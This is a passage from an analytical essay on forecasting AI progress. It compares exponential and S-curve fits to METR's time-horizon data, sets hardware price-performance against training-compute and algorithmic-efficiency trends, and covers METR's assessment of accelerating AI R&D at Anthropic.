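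### Tasks that need judgment

METR's follow-up work found similar exponential trends outside software, though the time horizons differed greatly in length. If AI's horizon in some field is a hundredth of its horizon in software but doubles just as fast, that field is 6.6 doublings behind. At 3.6 months per doubling, that is a constant lag of about two years, of the kind described earlier.

Work without a clear answer may not follow the same trend. METR found that its agents did worse on messier tasks, and that performance dropped substantially when scoring covered the whole result instead of relying on an automatic test. *AI R&amp;D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is METR's first update to include tasks chosen for the judgment they require. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains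 Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying MIT Technology Review, describes two of these tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These results show how well the models did in November 2026, but measuring how fast they are improving would require testing several generations of models on the same tasks. If judgment improves much more slowly than coding, AI could have a horizon of months on tasks with a checkable answer and still fall short of AGI. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses company data such as OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) to argue that horizons on AI companies' own research work are already far shorter than METR's.

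### An S-curve through the same data

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took METR's horizons for 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted an S-curve:

h = γ·σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set the curve's steepness and position. The best fit has its inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint's date. In its paper, METR had also fitted an S-curve and placed the inflection point far in the future.

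The S-curve's average squared error is 27.4, against 339.9 for METR's exponential. These correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes. But Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, because they fitted their curve to minimise errors in minutes, while METR fitted its exponential to minimise errors in the logarithm of task length.

When a fit uses minutes, the last few models largely determine its shape, and it can miss everything before 2024 by a large factor while adding little to the total error. Suppose a curve predicts two minutes for a model whose horizon is four, and 160 minutes for one whose horizon is 140. The errors are two and 20 minutes, so the second counts 100 times as much once squared. In logarithms, the first prediction is off by a full doubling and the second by about a fifth of one, so the first counts 27 times as much once squared. The S-curve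 also has three adjustable numbers to the exponential's two, and Ge and colleagues measured its error on the same data they used to fit it.

They also propose a second model that explains why growth might stop:

h = γ₁·B(d)·(1 + γ₂·R(d))

B is the ability of the base model, which comes from its size and training text. R is the contribution of reasoning, which is zero for models without reasoning training. Both follow S-curves, and γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The two multiply because reasoning only helps when the base is strong, and it then makes the base more useful. This time, Ge and colleagues fitted the model to individual successes and failures on METR's tasks.

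The base curve reaches its inflection point on 21 November 2024, soon after the first reasoning model came out, and the reasoning curve reaches its own on 6 June 2026. On this account, larger models and more data drove the early exponential growth until scaling became too expensive, reasoning drove growth after that, and another breakthrough will be needed once reasoning levels off too. The model's projection stays close to METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattens.

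Replacing the two S-curves with exponentials raised the error from 203.7 to 2,874.7, and replacing them with flexible curves called splines raised it to 511.8. Both alternatives use the same two-part model, though, and METR's single exponential has a smaller error than either.

If base ability had levelled off, as the account holds, models without reasoning training should have stopped improving. They still gained six points a year on Epoch AI's index, a little slower than the frontier's earlier pace, so growth in base ability may have slowed but hasn't stopped.

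Ge and colleagues say they aim to show how fragile exponential forecasts are. They don't claim to have shown that a plateau is coming, and they call continued exponential growth plausible. They also say that no one has tested the assumption that the two parts multiply. The abstract of *Position*, the version at ICML (a major machine-learning conference), also calls for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts but doesn't mention newer models.

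### What happens when S-curves multiply

The paper also contains a theorem about any number of technologies. Take k S-curves, each with a ceiling of 1 and midpoints spaced α apart, where α is at least 2, and multiply them:

f(x) = σ(x − α)·σ(x − 2α)·…·σ(x − kα)

Before the first midpoint, all k curves are rising, and f grows like e^(kx). Between the first and last midpoints, f is roughly exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²), because fewer technologies drive growth as each one levels off. After the last midpoint, f stays between 25% and 100% of its ceiling.

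The table works through three technologies with midpoints at 4, 8 and 12.

| x | f(x) | log₁₀ | Growth since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000000000037 | −10.4 | |
| 4 | 0.0000030 | −5.5 | 81,000-fold |
| 8 | 0.0088 | −2.1 | 2,900-fold |
| 12 | 0.49 | −0.3 | 56-fold |
| 16 | 0.98 | 0.0 | 2-fold |

On an ordinary axis, f seems to rise sharply between 8 and 12 and then suddenly stop growing. On a logarithmic axis, the slowdown begins much earlier, and growth weakens with every row. This must happen because the logarithm of an S-curve always bends downward, as does any sum of such logarithms.

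METR's line has instead steepened, with a shorter doubling time for recent models than for the whole series. A pure product of S-curves can't produce a shortening doubling time. The two-part model can, because the "1 +" in its formula lets the contribution from reasoning start at zero and then add a burst of growth. The theorem therefore describes a simpler case than the model Ge and colleagues fitted. In the simpler case, a logarithmic chart would give early warning of the plateau.

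### Both fits against later models

Anthropic's Opus 4.6 came out 73 days after Opus 4.5, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra 283 days after Opus 4.5. Each doubling time gives a predicted time horizon for the two later models, starting from METR's estimate of 320 minutes for Opus 4.5.

| Model | Doubling every 196.5 days | Doubling every 89 days | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 414 minutes (6.9 hours) | 565 minutes (9.4 hours) | 719 minutes (12 hours) |
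| GPT-6 Astra | 868 minutes (14.5 hours) | 2,900 minutes (48 hours) | about a work week |

Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 719 minutes was above both predictions, but its interval of 5 to 66 hours includes both. The starting value, 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, is also slightly too high for this comparison. In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had inflated the horizons of recent models, and only the Opus 4.6 estimate includes the correction. If the correction lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by a fifth, the predictions for Opus 4.6 would be 331 and 452 minutes, even further below its estimate.

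The two rates are easier to tell apart with Astra because more time had passed. If a work week is 40 hours, Astra's horizon is almost three times the slower rate's prediction and a little below the faster rate's. Going from 320 minutes to 40 hours in 283 days requires a doubling every 97 days. The Astra value is only a press description and comes from a new set of tasks, but it would have to be nearly three times too high to fit the slower rate.

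To test the S-curve, we need its ceiling. Ge and colleagues don't state it, but we can work out an upper limit from their other numbers. An average squared error of 27.4 over 15 models adds up to 411, so the curve can't be off by more than about 20 minutes for any one model. METR's estimate for GPT-5 at the time was 137 minutes, so the curve was at 157 minutes or less when GPT-5 came out in August 2025. That was two months after the inflection point, where the curve reaches half its ceiling, so the ceiling must be below 315 minutes, or five and a quarter hours. If the curve was off by the typical five minutes for GPT-5, the ceiling is below 285 minutes.

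The preprint's 15 models don't include Opus 4.5, although METR had added it to its chart, at 289 minutes, seven weeks before the date on the preprint. That result would have been very close to the fit's ceiling or above it. Opus 4.6's result, 719 minutes, is more than twice the highest ceiling the fit allows.

Some of that gap comes from METR's change of tasks, which raised GPT-5's horizon from 137 to 214 minutes. Raising the S-curve's limit in proportion puts it at about 8.2 hours. Opus 4.6 is still well above that limit, and even the bottom of Mythos Preview's interval, 8.5 hours, is slightly above it. The single S-curve with an inflection in June 2025 therefore does not correctly describe METR's measure.

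The two-part model is harder to rule out because it matched METR's exponential until mid-2026. At one doubling every seven months from GPT-5's 137 minutes, the horizon would be about six hours on 6 June 2026, the midpoint of the reasoning curve. From there, reasoning can at most double the total. If base ability grew at the seven-month rate before its own midpoint, it had reached about 86% of its ceiling by that date. The plateau would then be no higher than about 14 hours, or 22 after the same adjustment for the new tasks. Astra's one-week horizon is nearly twice the higher figure. The calculation is rough and relies on the least exact value in the series, but it is evidence against a plateau that began in the summer of 2026.

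### Why early data can't fix a ceiling

METR gives two reasons for not fitting an S-curve. It sees no sign of a slowdown, and small differences in early data can lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. The second reason also means the data can't rule out a ceiling.

Long before its midpoint t0, a logistic curve y with ceiling K is almost the same as the exponential K·e^(r(t−t0)). The ratio of the logistic to the exponential is 1 − y/K, so the S-curve is below the exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. At 10% of the ceiling, it is 10% lower, or 0.15 of a doubling. The gap grows to 0.4 of a doubling at 25% of the ceiling and one doubling at the midpoint, and reaches two doublings only at 75%.

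The 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, a range of 2.1 doublings. A single estimate that imprecise can't show whether progress has reached its inflection point. Combining many models helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because their estimates rely on the same few long tasks and the same human timings. Researchers also have to estimate the growth rate of the matching exponential from the same data points.

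Once an S-curve has passed its midpoint, new data soon distinguish it from an exponential. The exponential keeps doubling, while the S-curve has less than one doubling left. Four doubling times after the midpoint, the exponential is 17 times as high as the S-curve. Data from 2026 can therefore refute a ceiling of about five hours, even though the data up to November 2025 couldn't.

A higher ceiling is still compatible with everything METR has measured. Suppose horizons will level off at 400 hours, or ten working weeks. Astra's 40 hours would be a tenth of that, and horizons would be behind an exponential by about 17 days of progress at the current pace, which no one could detect. Yet the inflection point would be less than a year away, because going from 10% to 50% of the ceiling takes 3.2 of the original doubling times.

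Whether the trend is straight also depends on the scale. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) tested how far the time humans take on a task falls short of that standard. He used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to estimate how hard tasks of each length are for AI, without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time.

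Difficulty for AI barely changes between two-minute and 30-minute tasks but rises almost in a straight line at other lengths. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. Most of the gain from GPT-4 to o1 was in the easy range, so METR's chart makes progress in 2023 and 2024 look faster than it was. The gain from o1 to Opus 4.5 was in a harder range, so progress since then, measured by difficulty for AI, has sped up more than the chart suggests.

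### Longer and costlier runs

A longer horizon could also come partly from spending more on each attempt, a possibility Rein discusses in a podcast interview, AXRP's *47* (2026). METR doesn't hold the cost of a run constant. It checks whether each model had a large enough text budget, so a model that makes good use of a long, expensive run gets credit for it.

If spending explained most of the trend, growth would soon become unaffordable. Suppose the horizon rises with the square root of the budget. Increasing the horizon tenfold each year would then require increasing the budget a hundredfold each year. Running the AI on a task would quickly cost more than hiring a person, and few customers would pay for a longer horizon even though it would remain possible in principle.

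The point at which that happens also moves, because human labour for longer tasks costs more. At $150 an hour, a 40-hour task costs $6,000. If the cost of an AI run grows only in proportion to task length, AI stays as cheap relative to a person as before.

A better check is to give old and new models the same budget. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR has done this for one problem, the NanoGPT speedrun, which is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run on improving an already highly optimised entry. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 cut the training time by about 1% and 1.5%. The spending limit was the same for every model, so it can't explain the difference.

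METR also used the contest to compare the models with people. The expenditure horizon is METR's term for the budget at which a person and an AI achieve the same improvement. People needed about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% gain, though METR considers that number very uncertain. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Above that, a person still achieved more than the best model.

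## Whether AI trails hardware

Time horizons and benchmark scores measure how fast AI is improving, but premise 3 of the objection is about AI's progress relative to hardware. AI has often gained an ability years after the hardware for it existed. However, the computing power that companies use to train AI has grown far faster than the computing power a dollar buys, so by that measure AI isn't falling behind.

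### The case for a lag

The roboticist Hans Moravec thought that slow computers had held AI back for decades. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he estimated that computers in general became 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, while those running AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS (million instructions per second). Early AI centres had some of the largest computers of their day, but as funding tightened and research groups multiplied, they bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. A typical AI computer cost a few million dollars in the 1960s and about $10,000 by the mid-1980s.

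After 1990 the computing power available to an AI program doubled yearly, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. According to Moravec, a robot needed 1 MIPS to track a white line, 10 MIPS to follow a complicated grey patch and 100 MIPS to follow a road. He argues that AI keeps pace with the hardware researchers can afford, and that their budgets caused the 30-year lag. A chart of the computing power used for AI would have shown a plateau while hardware in general kept improving. The plateau ended once researchers bought faster computers.

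Kurzweil's dates of 2023 for brain-scale hardware at $1,000 and 2029 for AGI imply a lag of about six years, which he attributes to software. Carroll compared the fastest supercomputers with the power needed to simulate a whole brain. He found that they would reach it before Moore's law ended, which he estimated would happen in about 2025, so the halt in chip progress would come too late to prevent AI. That left software, which he called "much more tricky to predict".

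Moravec and Carroll disagree partly because they count different machines. Moravec knew that the best supercomputers of 1998 were within a factor of 100 of his estimate of the brain's computing power, but he thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person. He expected AI to wait until that much computing cost about $1,000. AI companies didn't wait, and Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Amazon and Anthropic's New Carlisle data centre alone at $35 billion.

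### How much computing a brain does

Measuring how many years AI trails hardware requires knowing when hardware became good enough, which depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power. Moravec started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. It detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about 1,000 million instructions per second (MIPS). The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so he estimated its computing power at 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second.

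Kurzweil's 2001 estimate of the brain's computing power, 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, is 200 times Moravec's. At Kurzweil's 2024 prices, $1,000 buys about 1.35 × 10^14 calculations per second, which is enough to match the brain by Moravec's estimate. Price-performance would have to improve about 150-fold to reach Kurzweil's estimate, which would take until about 2035 if it doubles every 1.7 years. If AGI arrived in 2029, it would come about six years after the hardware by Moravec's estimate and about six years before it by Kurzweil's.

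Both figures estimate the computing power needed to run a mind, and training one may take far more. Moravec expected factories to train robots' programs on computers perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as those in the robots. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. A brain would need about 160,000 years to perform that many at the speed Moravec estimated, or about 800 years at Kurzweil's. An operation on a chip may not correspond to one in a brain, and evolution may have given the brain a head start. Still, people learn within decades, which suggests that AI's methods also lag behind its hardware, though nobody knows by how many years.

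### How fast hardware gets cheaper

Epoch AI measures the price-performance of AI chips by dividing the combined performance of the chips sold each quarter by what buyers spent on them, in constant dollars. From 2023 to 2025, price-performance rose by 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. That is close to the older trend in Jurvetson's 128-year chart, which is about 46% a year. Comparing two Nvidia chips over a longer period shows the same rate. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost in 2016 but delivers roughly 200 times the performance. That is about 37 times as much per dollar, or 49% a year over nine years.

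Price-performance improved in steps, rising by only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubling each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Somebody looking at the data in mid-2024 could easily have mistaken the wait for new chips for a plateau.

The rate also depends on what counts as performance. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number it handles. So a chip that doubles its speed by using numbers half as long shows no improvement on this measure, even though AI developers can train models faster with it. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) counts only 32-bit operations, which are more precise and slower than those in most AI training. Both series use purchase prices and exclude electricity costs.

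Older estimates are mostly lower. Epoch AI's own 2024 estimate was about 30% a year (Rahman, 2024, *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year*). AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) found that computing per dollar had grown tenfold about every four years for a quarter of a century, or 78% a year. In data from about 2011 to 2017, tenfold growth took 10 to 16 years, or 15% to 26% a year. Grace (2017) estimated about 12 years, or 21% a year, but warned that the price data were messy and inconsistent.

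Part of that slowdown may come from the choice of measure. AI Impacts used 32-bit speed and a general benchmark, which don't capture what AI developers gained from shorter number formats and circuits designed for neural networks. Growth had also been uneven before. The economist William Nordhaus, whose estimates AI Impacts reports, found growth of less than 30% a year in the 1960s and 1970s and about 80% a year after 1980, so one slow decade was weak evidence of a ceiling.

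### Why training compute grows faster

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model. Epoch AI estimates it for each model and fits a trend through the largest ones. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the same rate for the most compute-intensive models, and Epoch AI finds growth of 4.4-fold a year since 2010 for a broader group.

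In a separate analysis, mostly of models since 2018, Epoch AI splits the growth in training compute into three factors. Each year, chips became 1.41 times as fast, developers used 1.69 times as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.53 times as long. Multiplied together, these give growth of about 3.6 times a year, which is less than the 4.17 Epoch AI gets from training compute directly because some models lack data for some of the factors.

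Chips have become more expensive as well as faster, so the price of computing has fallen more slowly than chip speed has risen. The table divides the same growth among falling computing prices, rising spending on chips and longer runs, first using the older estimate of price-performance and then the newer one. The shares are calculated on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply.

| Source of growth | If price-performance rises 30% a year | If it rises 49% a year |
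|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 1.30× (20%) | 1.49× (31%) |
| More spending on chips | 1.83× (47%) | 1.60× (36%) |
| Longer runs | 1.53× (33%) | 1.53× (33%) |

On either estimate, at least two-thirds of the growth came from buying more hardware and using it for longer. Longer runs also cost money, because they occupy chips that could do other work. Company accounts also suggest that much of the growth comes from spending. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts annual growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI, although those totals include the cost of serving users.

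Training compute growing fivefold a year increases about 3,100-fold in five years, while hardware price-performance growing 49% a year improves about sevenfold. On a logarithmic chart, the line for training compute is four times as steep as the line for hardware. If AI's place on the chart depended on the computing that goes into it, adding AI would bend the line upwards.

The hardware used for frontier training grows about 2.4-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. The world's stock of Nvidia computing power grows at a similar rate, 2.3-fold a year. Most of the remaining growth in training compute comes from longer training runs.

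The trend in the past year or so is less certain, since companies seldom publish the figures. The largest training run Epoch AI knows of is still the one for Grok 4, which came out in 2025. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which would mean that better software accounted for more of the improvement.

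### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by how much less training compute it takes each year to reach the same ability. If reaching a given score took 10^25 operations last year and takes 10^24 this year, efficiency has grown tenfold. This measure includes gains from better training data as well as better algorithms, because the calculation can't separate them.

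One way to estimate the rate is to choose a level of ability, find the models that reached it with the least compute so far, and draw a line through them. The other is to fit an equation that relates ability to compute and time. *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study led by Anson Ho, begins with a standard formula for a model's prediction error, or loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of adjustable values in the model, D is the amount of training data, and E is the error that no model can avoid. The other symbols are constants. The study assumes that progress acts like an exponential increase in N and D, so that each year a model of a given size behaves as if it were larger and had been trained on more data. The fitted improvement is about threefold a year for 2012 to 2023, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64.

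Ho and colleagues later applied their combined scale of model abilities to the question and estimated sixfold a year, with intervals from twofold to 50-fold. Two other methods in the same paper gave tenfold and 20-fold. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, applies the line-drawing method to models from 2023 to 2025. The median across ability levels is 16-fold a year. A weighted average of the same lines, with weights the author chose by judgement, gives about 60-fold.

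The estimates cover different periods and different stages of training. The threefold estimate covers only the first stage, when a model learns from a large body of text. The later estimates include some of the gains from further training. In its post, Epoch AI estimates that the gain from early reasoning models alone was roughly tenfold on some benchmarks.

MIRI also measures catch-up, meaning how little compute a later model needs to match an existing ability. Later models have an advantage because they can train on the outputs of a larger model, a technique called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of the model it copied for about 3% of the training compute. The apparent 30-fold gain in efficiency leaves out the compute used to train the larger model. Distillation could not have been used to reach that ability first, because it requires a model that already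 has it.

Small samples can produce absurd rates. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. If that gain were repeated every month for a year, efficiency would improve more than 200-million-fold. The statistical approach assumes instead that every company's software is equally good on a given date, and correcting this could make growth as much as nine times slower than the 2024 study found.

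How much progress seems to come from algorithms also depends on the performance target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* discusses a finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network, fell 44-fold in seven years. Algorithms would seem to matter less if the target were easier, because early models could have reached it just by using more compute. With a harder target, early models might have needed an enormous amount of compute, and nearly all the progress would seem to come from algorithms.

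| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per dollar (AI Impacts) | 1940s–2014 | 1.6× | 18 months |
| Computing per dollar (Grace) | about 2011–2017 | 1.2× | 43 months |
| AI chips, performance per dollar (Epoch AI) | 2023–2025 | 1.5× | 21 months |
| Training compute (Epoch AI) | since 2020 | 5× | 5 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency, images (Epoch AI) | 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 16 months |
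| Algorithmic efficiency, 2024 study | 2012–2023 | 3× | 8 months |
| Algorithmic efficiency (Ho and colleagues) | to 2025 | 6× | 5 months |
| Catch-up efficiency (MIRI) | 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–3 months |

Epoch AI's post gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all stages of training, with an 80% range of 2 to 50 times. All the central estimates for language models are well above the growth rate of price-performance, though the low end of the 2024 study's interval is about equal to it.

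*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that agree on a rate of algorithmic progress between three- and fourfold a year. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one source is a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and another, *The Price of Progress* (2025), measures the price of running a model rather than the compute needed to train it. The price of a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, and removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware leaves the threefold figure.

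### New programs on old computers

Running new programs on old machines is a more direct way to measure what software contributes. In chess, *Measuring hardware overhang* did this with Stockfish, the strongest engine of 2020. IBM needed a supercomputer, Deep Blue, to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, but Stockfish could play at that level on a 1994 desktop computer with a 486 processor. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Stockfish 8 loses about 400 of its 3,400 Elo points when limited to a 1997 PC, which still leaves it far above Kasparov.

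An ordinary computer was fast enough for world-champion chess before any program could play that well on it. The tester estimates this gap, called the overhang, at about ten years. It is the clearest measurement of AI trailing hardware. The result may not apply to today's models, because neural-network chess programs lost more of their strength on slow hardware.

The same result weakens Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power. He had checked it against Deep Blue, whose chess chips he counted as equal to 3 million MIPS (million instructions per second), or a thirtieth of his brain estimate. A 100 MHz 486 runs at about 100 MIPS at most. If he had used Stockfish on that machine for the comparison, the same reasoning would have put the whole brain at 3,000 MIPS, three times his figure for the retina.

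The reverse test runs an old program on a new computer. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Rebel 6 lost all 1,000 games against Stockfish, so faster hardware alone did not make it competitive. The exact gap can't be calculated because Rebel 6 lost every game, but by the usual statistical rule it is at least about 1,000 Elo points.

OpenAI's language model gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, does substantially better on a broad test of knowledge than GPT-3 did in 2020, although both took the same amount of compute to train. The computing power for the later model therefore existed at least five years before the model did. But if OpenAI used data from larger models that did not exist in 2020, part of the improvement may have depended on those models.

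A comment on *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* makes the broader objection that these tests show a good program can run on an old computer, but not that anyone could have written it at the time. Researchers find good methods by trial and error, and they would have run fewer experiments if each had cost more. In that case, software lags hardware because developing it requires cheap computing, and some lag would be unavoidable.

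### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how far algorithmic gains depend on the amount of compute. They trained small Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and small LSTMs, an older design, and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same loss. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run.

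They also removed later improvements from the Transformer, such as better ways to encode word order. Most of these gave less than a twofold gain, and that gain was about the same at every size they tested. The improvements also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains over the LSTM gives a predicted 21.7-fold total gain, but the combined models achieved a 7.9-fold gain.

Extrapolating the results to 2023 training budgets gives a 3,360-fold gain since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The move from LSTMs to early Transformers contributes a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and data contributes 3.7. Together they account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Algorithms may have improved more slowly than hardware for developers with small training budgets. With only 10^16 operations, the total gain might be about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would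 bring in ten years.

The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. If developers invent nothing new but train the same kind of Transformer with more compute each year, efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM but doesn't rise relative to a slightly simpler Transformer. Some of the gains that the other studies attribute to better algorithms may therefore come from spending more on compute, and those gains would stop if compute stopped growing.

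Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from runs no larger than roughly a ten-thousandth of the size of those they draw conclusions about, and they left out reasoning and other later training. They also didn't test training data, which may matter more than either. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han compared model designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. They say a naive reading of their result suggests that better data brought most of the progress up to 2024.

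Neil Thompson, who supervised the work on LSTMs and Transformers, had earlier found with Ge and Manso that linear gains in performance needed exponentially more computing power. Loss follows a similar pattern. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) uses an exponent of 0.063 to describe how avoidable loss falls as compute grows, so each doubling of compute removes about 4% of the avoidable loss. Halving that loss takes about 16 doublings, or 60,000 times as much compute. This would take 32 years if compute doubled every two years, close to Moore's law, and about seven years if it grew fivefold a year.

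### Constant lag, widening lag or no lag

Premise 3 is well supported if it means only that AI gained some abilities after the hardware for them existed. Determining whether that lag is constant or widening would require measuring it on the same task at several dates. The chess test and the GPT-3 comparison cover two dates, but they involve different tasks.

| Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|
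| World-champion chess on a 1994 PC | A lag of about ten years, of unknown trend |
| A 2025 model that beats GPT-3 with equal training compute | A lag of up to five years, of unknown trend |
| New vision abilities at each tenfold gain in speed | A constant lag or none, behind the hardware researchers had |
| AI programs at 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 | A widening lag that later began to close |
| Algorithmic gains on small training budgets | A widening lag for developers who can't scale up |
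| Training compute up fivefold a year | No lag in inputs |
| Time horizons up about tenfold a year | No lag in growth rate |
| Avoidable loss down about 4% per doubling of compute | A widening lag, if loss is the measure of ability |

The last two rows can describe the same models. If training compute grows fivefold in a year and nothing else changes, avoidable loss falls by about 10%. Over a year of actual progress, the length of tasks that models complete has grown about tenfold. Hardware price-performance rises by 49% a year, so AI looks almost stalled when measured by loss and several times faster than hardware when measured by task length. A unit of loss, an hour of human work and a calculation per second can't be converted into one another, so the data can't show which comparison is right.

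Training compute can at least be compared with hardware, because both are measured in operations. But its fivefold growth comes mostly from companies spending more, and the growth doesn't measure how much the models improved. A company could double its training compute without getting a better model, and some recent models have improved without much more compute.

The growth rate of AI hardware can depend on how it is measured. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year, measured by 8-bit operations. It had grown 4.6-fold by an index of how well the same chips run AI agents, which also counts memory and the connections between chips.

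## Evidence from inside AI companies

AI companies have evidence about their progress that public charts don't include. They test new models months before releasing them, and they know how much of the research their AI systems already do. If AI is speeding up its own development, the growth curve should bend upward before it flattens, and the companies would see the evidence first.

In the autumn of 2026, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Two weeks later, Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to argue that AI can reliably do only a few minutes of real research work without help. Both claims could be right, because the first is about how fast AI is improving and the second is about what it can do now.

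### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had access to Anthropic's data and staff from 12 August to 29 October, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included some 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). As thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recounts, METR could examine:

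- benchmark scores for unreleased models;
- training compute, and past gains in the efficiency of algorithms and data;
- headcount, and records of which staff had contributed to which advances;
- the amount of code written and the money spent on running AI agents;
- staff surveys, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own.

METR estimates that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as from March 2024 to October 2025. METR calls the estimate highly uncertain and wouldn't be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3.

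The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR finds that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The comparison period starts in March 2024, a month before the 90% speedup reported in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, so METR isn't just measuring the arrival of reasoning models again.

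METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the speedup in Anthropic's progress. Compute could still account for much of that progress, because it may have kept growing at its old rate.

### How unreleased models change the trend

Anthropic had already reported a speedup of 1.7 times when it released Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic hasn't released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively.

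These models help determine whether Anthropic's progress sped up permanently or made a single jump in April, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. Thezvi thinks the public models alone could reasonably suggest a single jump followed by a return to the old pace, but that the internal scores rule this out.

In the spring, the data weren't enough to settle the question. Anthropic had fitted one line to its scores before a chosen model and another after it. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, by forecastingaifutures, shows that the result depended heavily on the choice of model. With the break at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28, but the second line then covered only two months and consisted almost entirely of the jump to Mythos Preview.

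A one-off jump should affect the apparent growth rate less over a longer period. Suppose Mythos Preview was five points above the old trend and growth then returned to 15.5 points a year. Over the five months from Opus 4.5's release in November to April, the jump would nearly double the apparent rate. Over the eleven months to October, it would raise the rate to only about 1.35 times the old one. METR's estimate of 1.9 and even the bottom of its interval are well above that.

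The result also depends on whose models are in the data. When METR includes all developers, the speedup falls from 1.9 to 1.4 times. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Across other choices of method, the speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

Catching up could have a similar effect. If Anthropic was eight points behind the leading company in October 2025 and caught up over a year in which the leader gained 15, Anthropic would have gained 23 points, about 1.5 times as many, even though the frontier hadn't sped up. Epoch's public index fits this possibility better than a general doubling in the pace of progress, since the record score rose at almost the same rate before and after August 2025. But that comparison ended in June, before Anthropic had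 finished training any of the three models.

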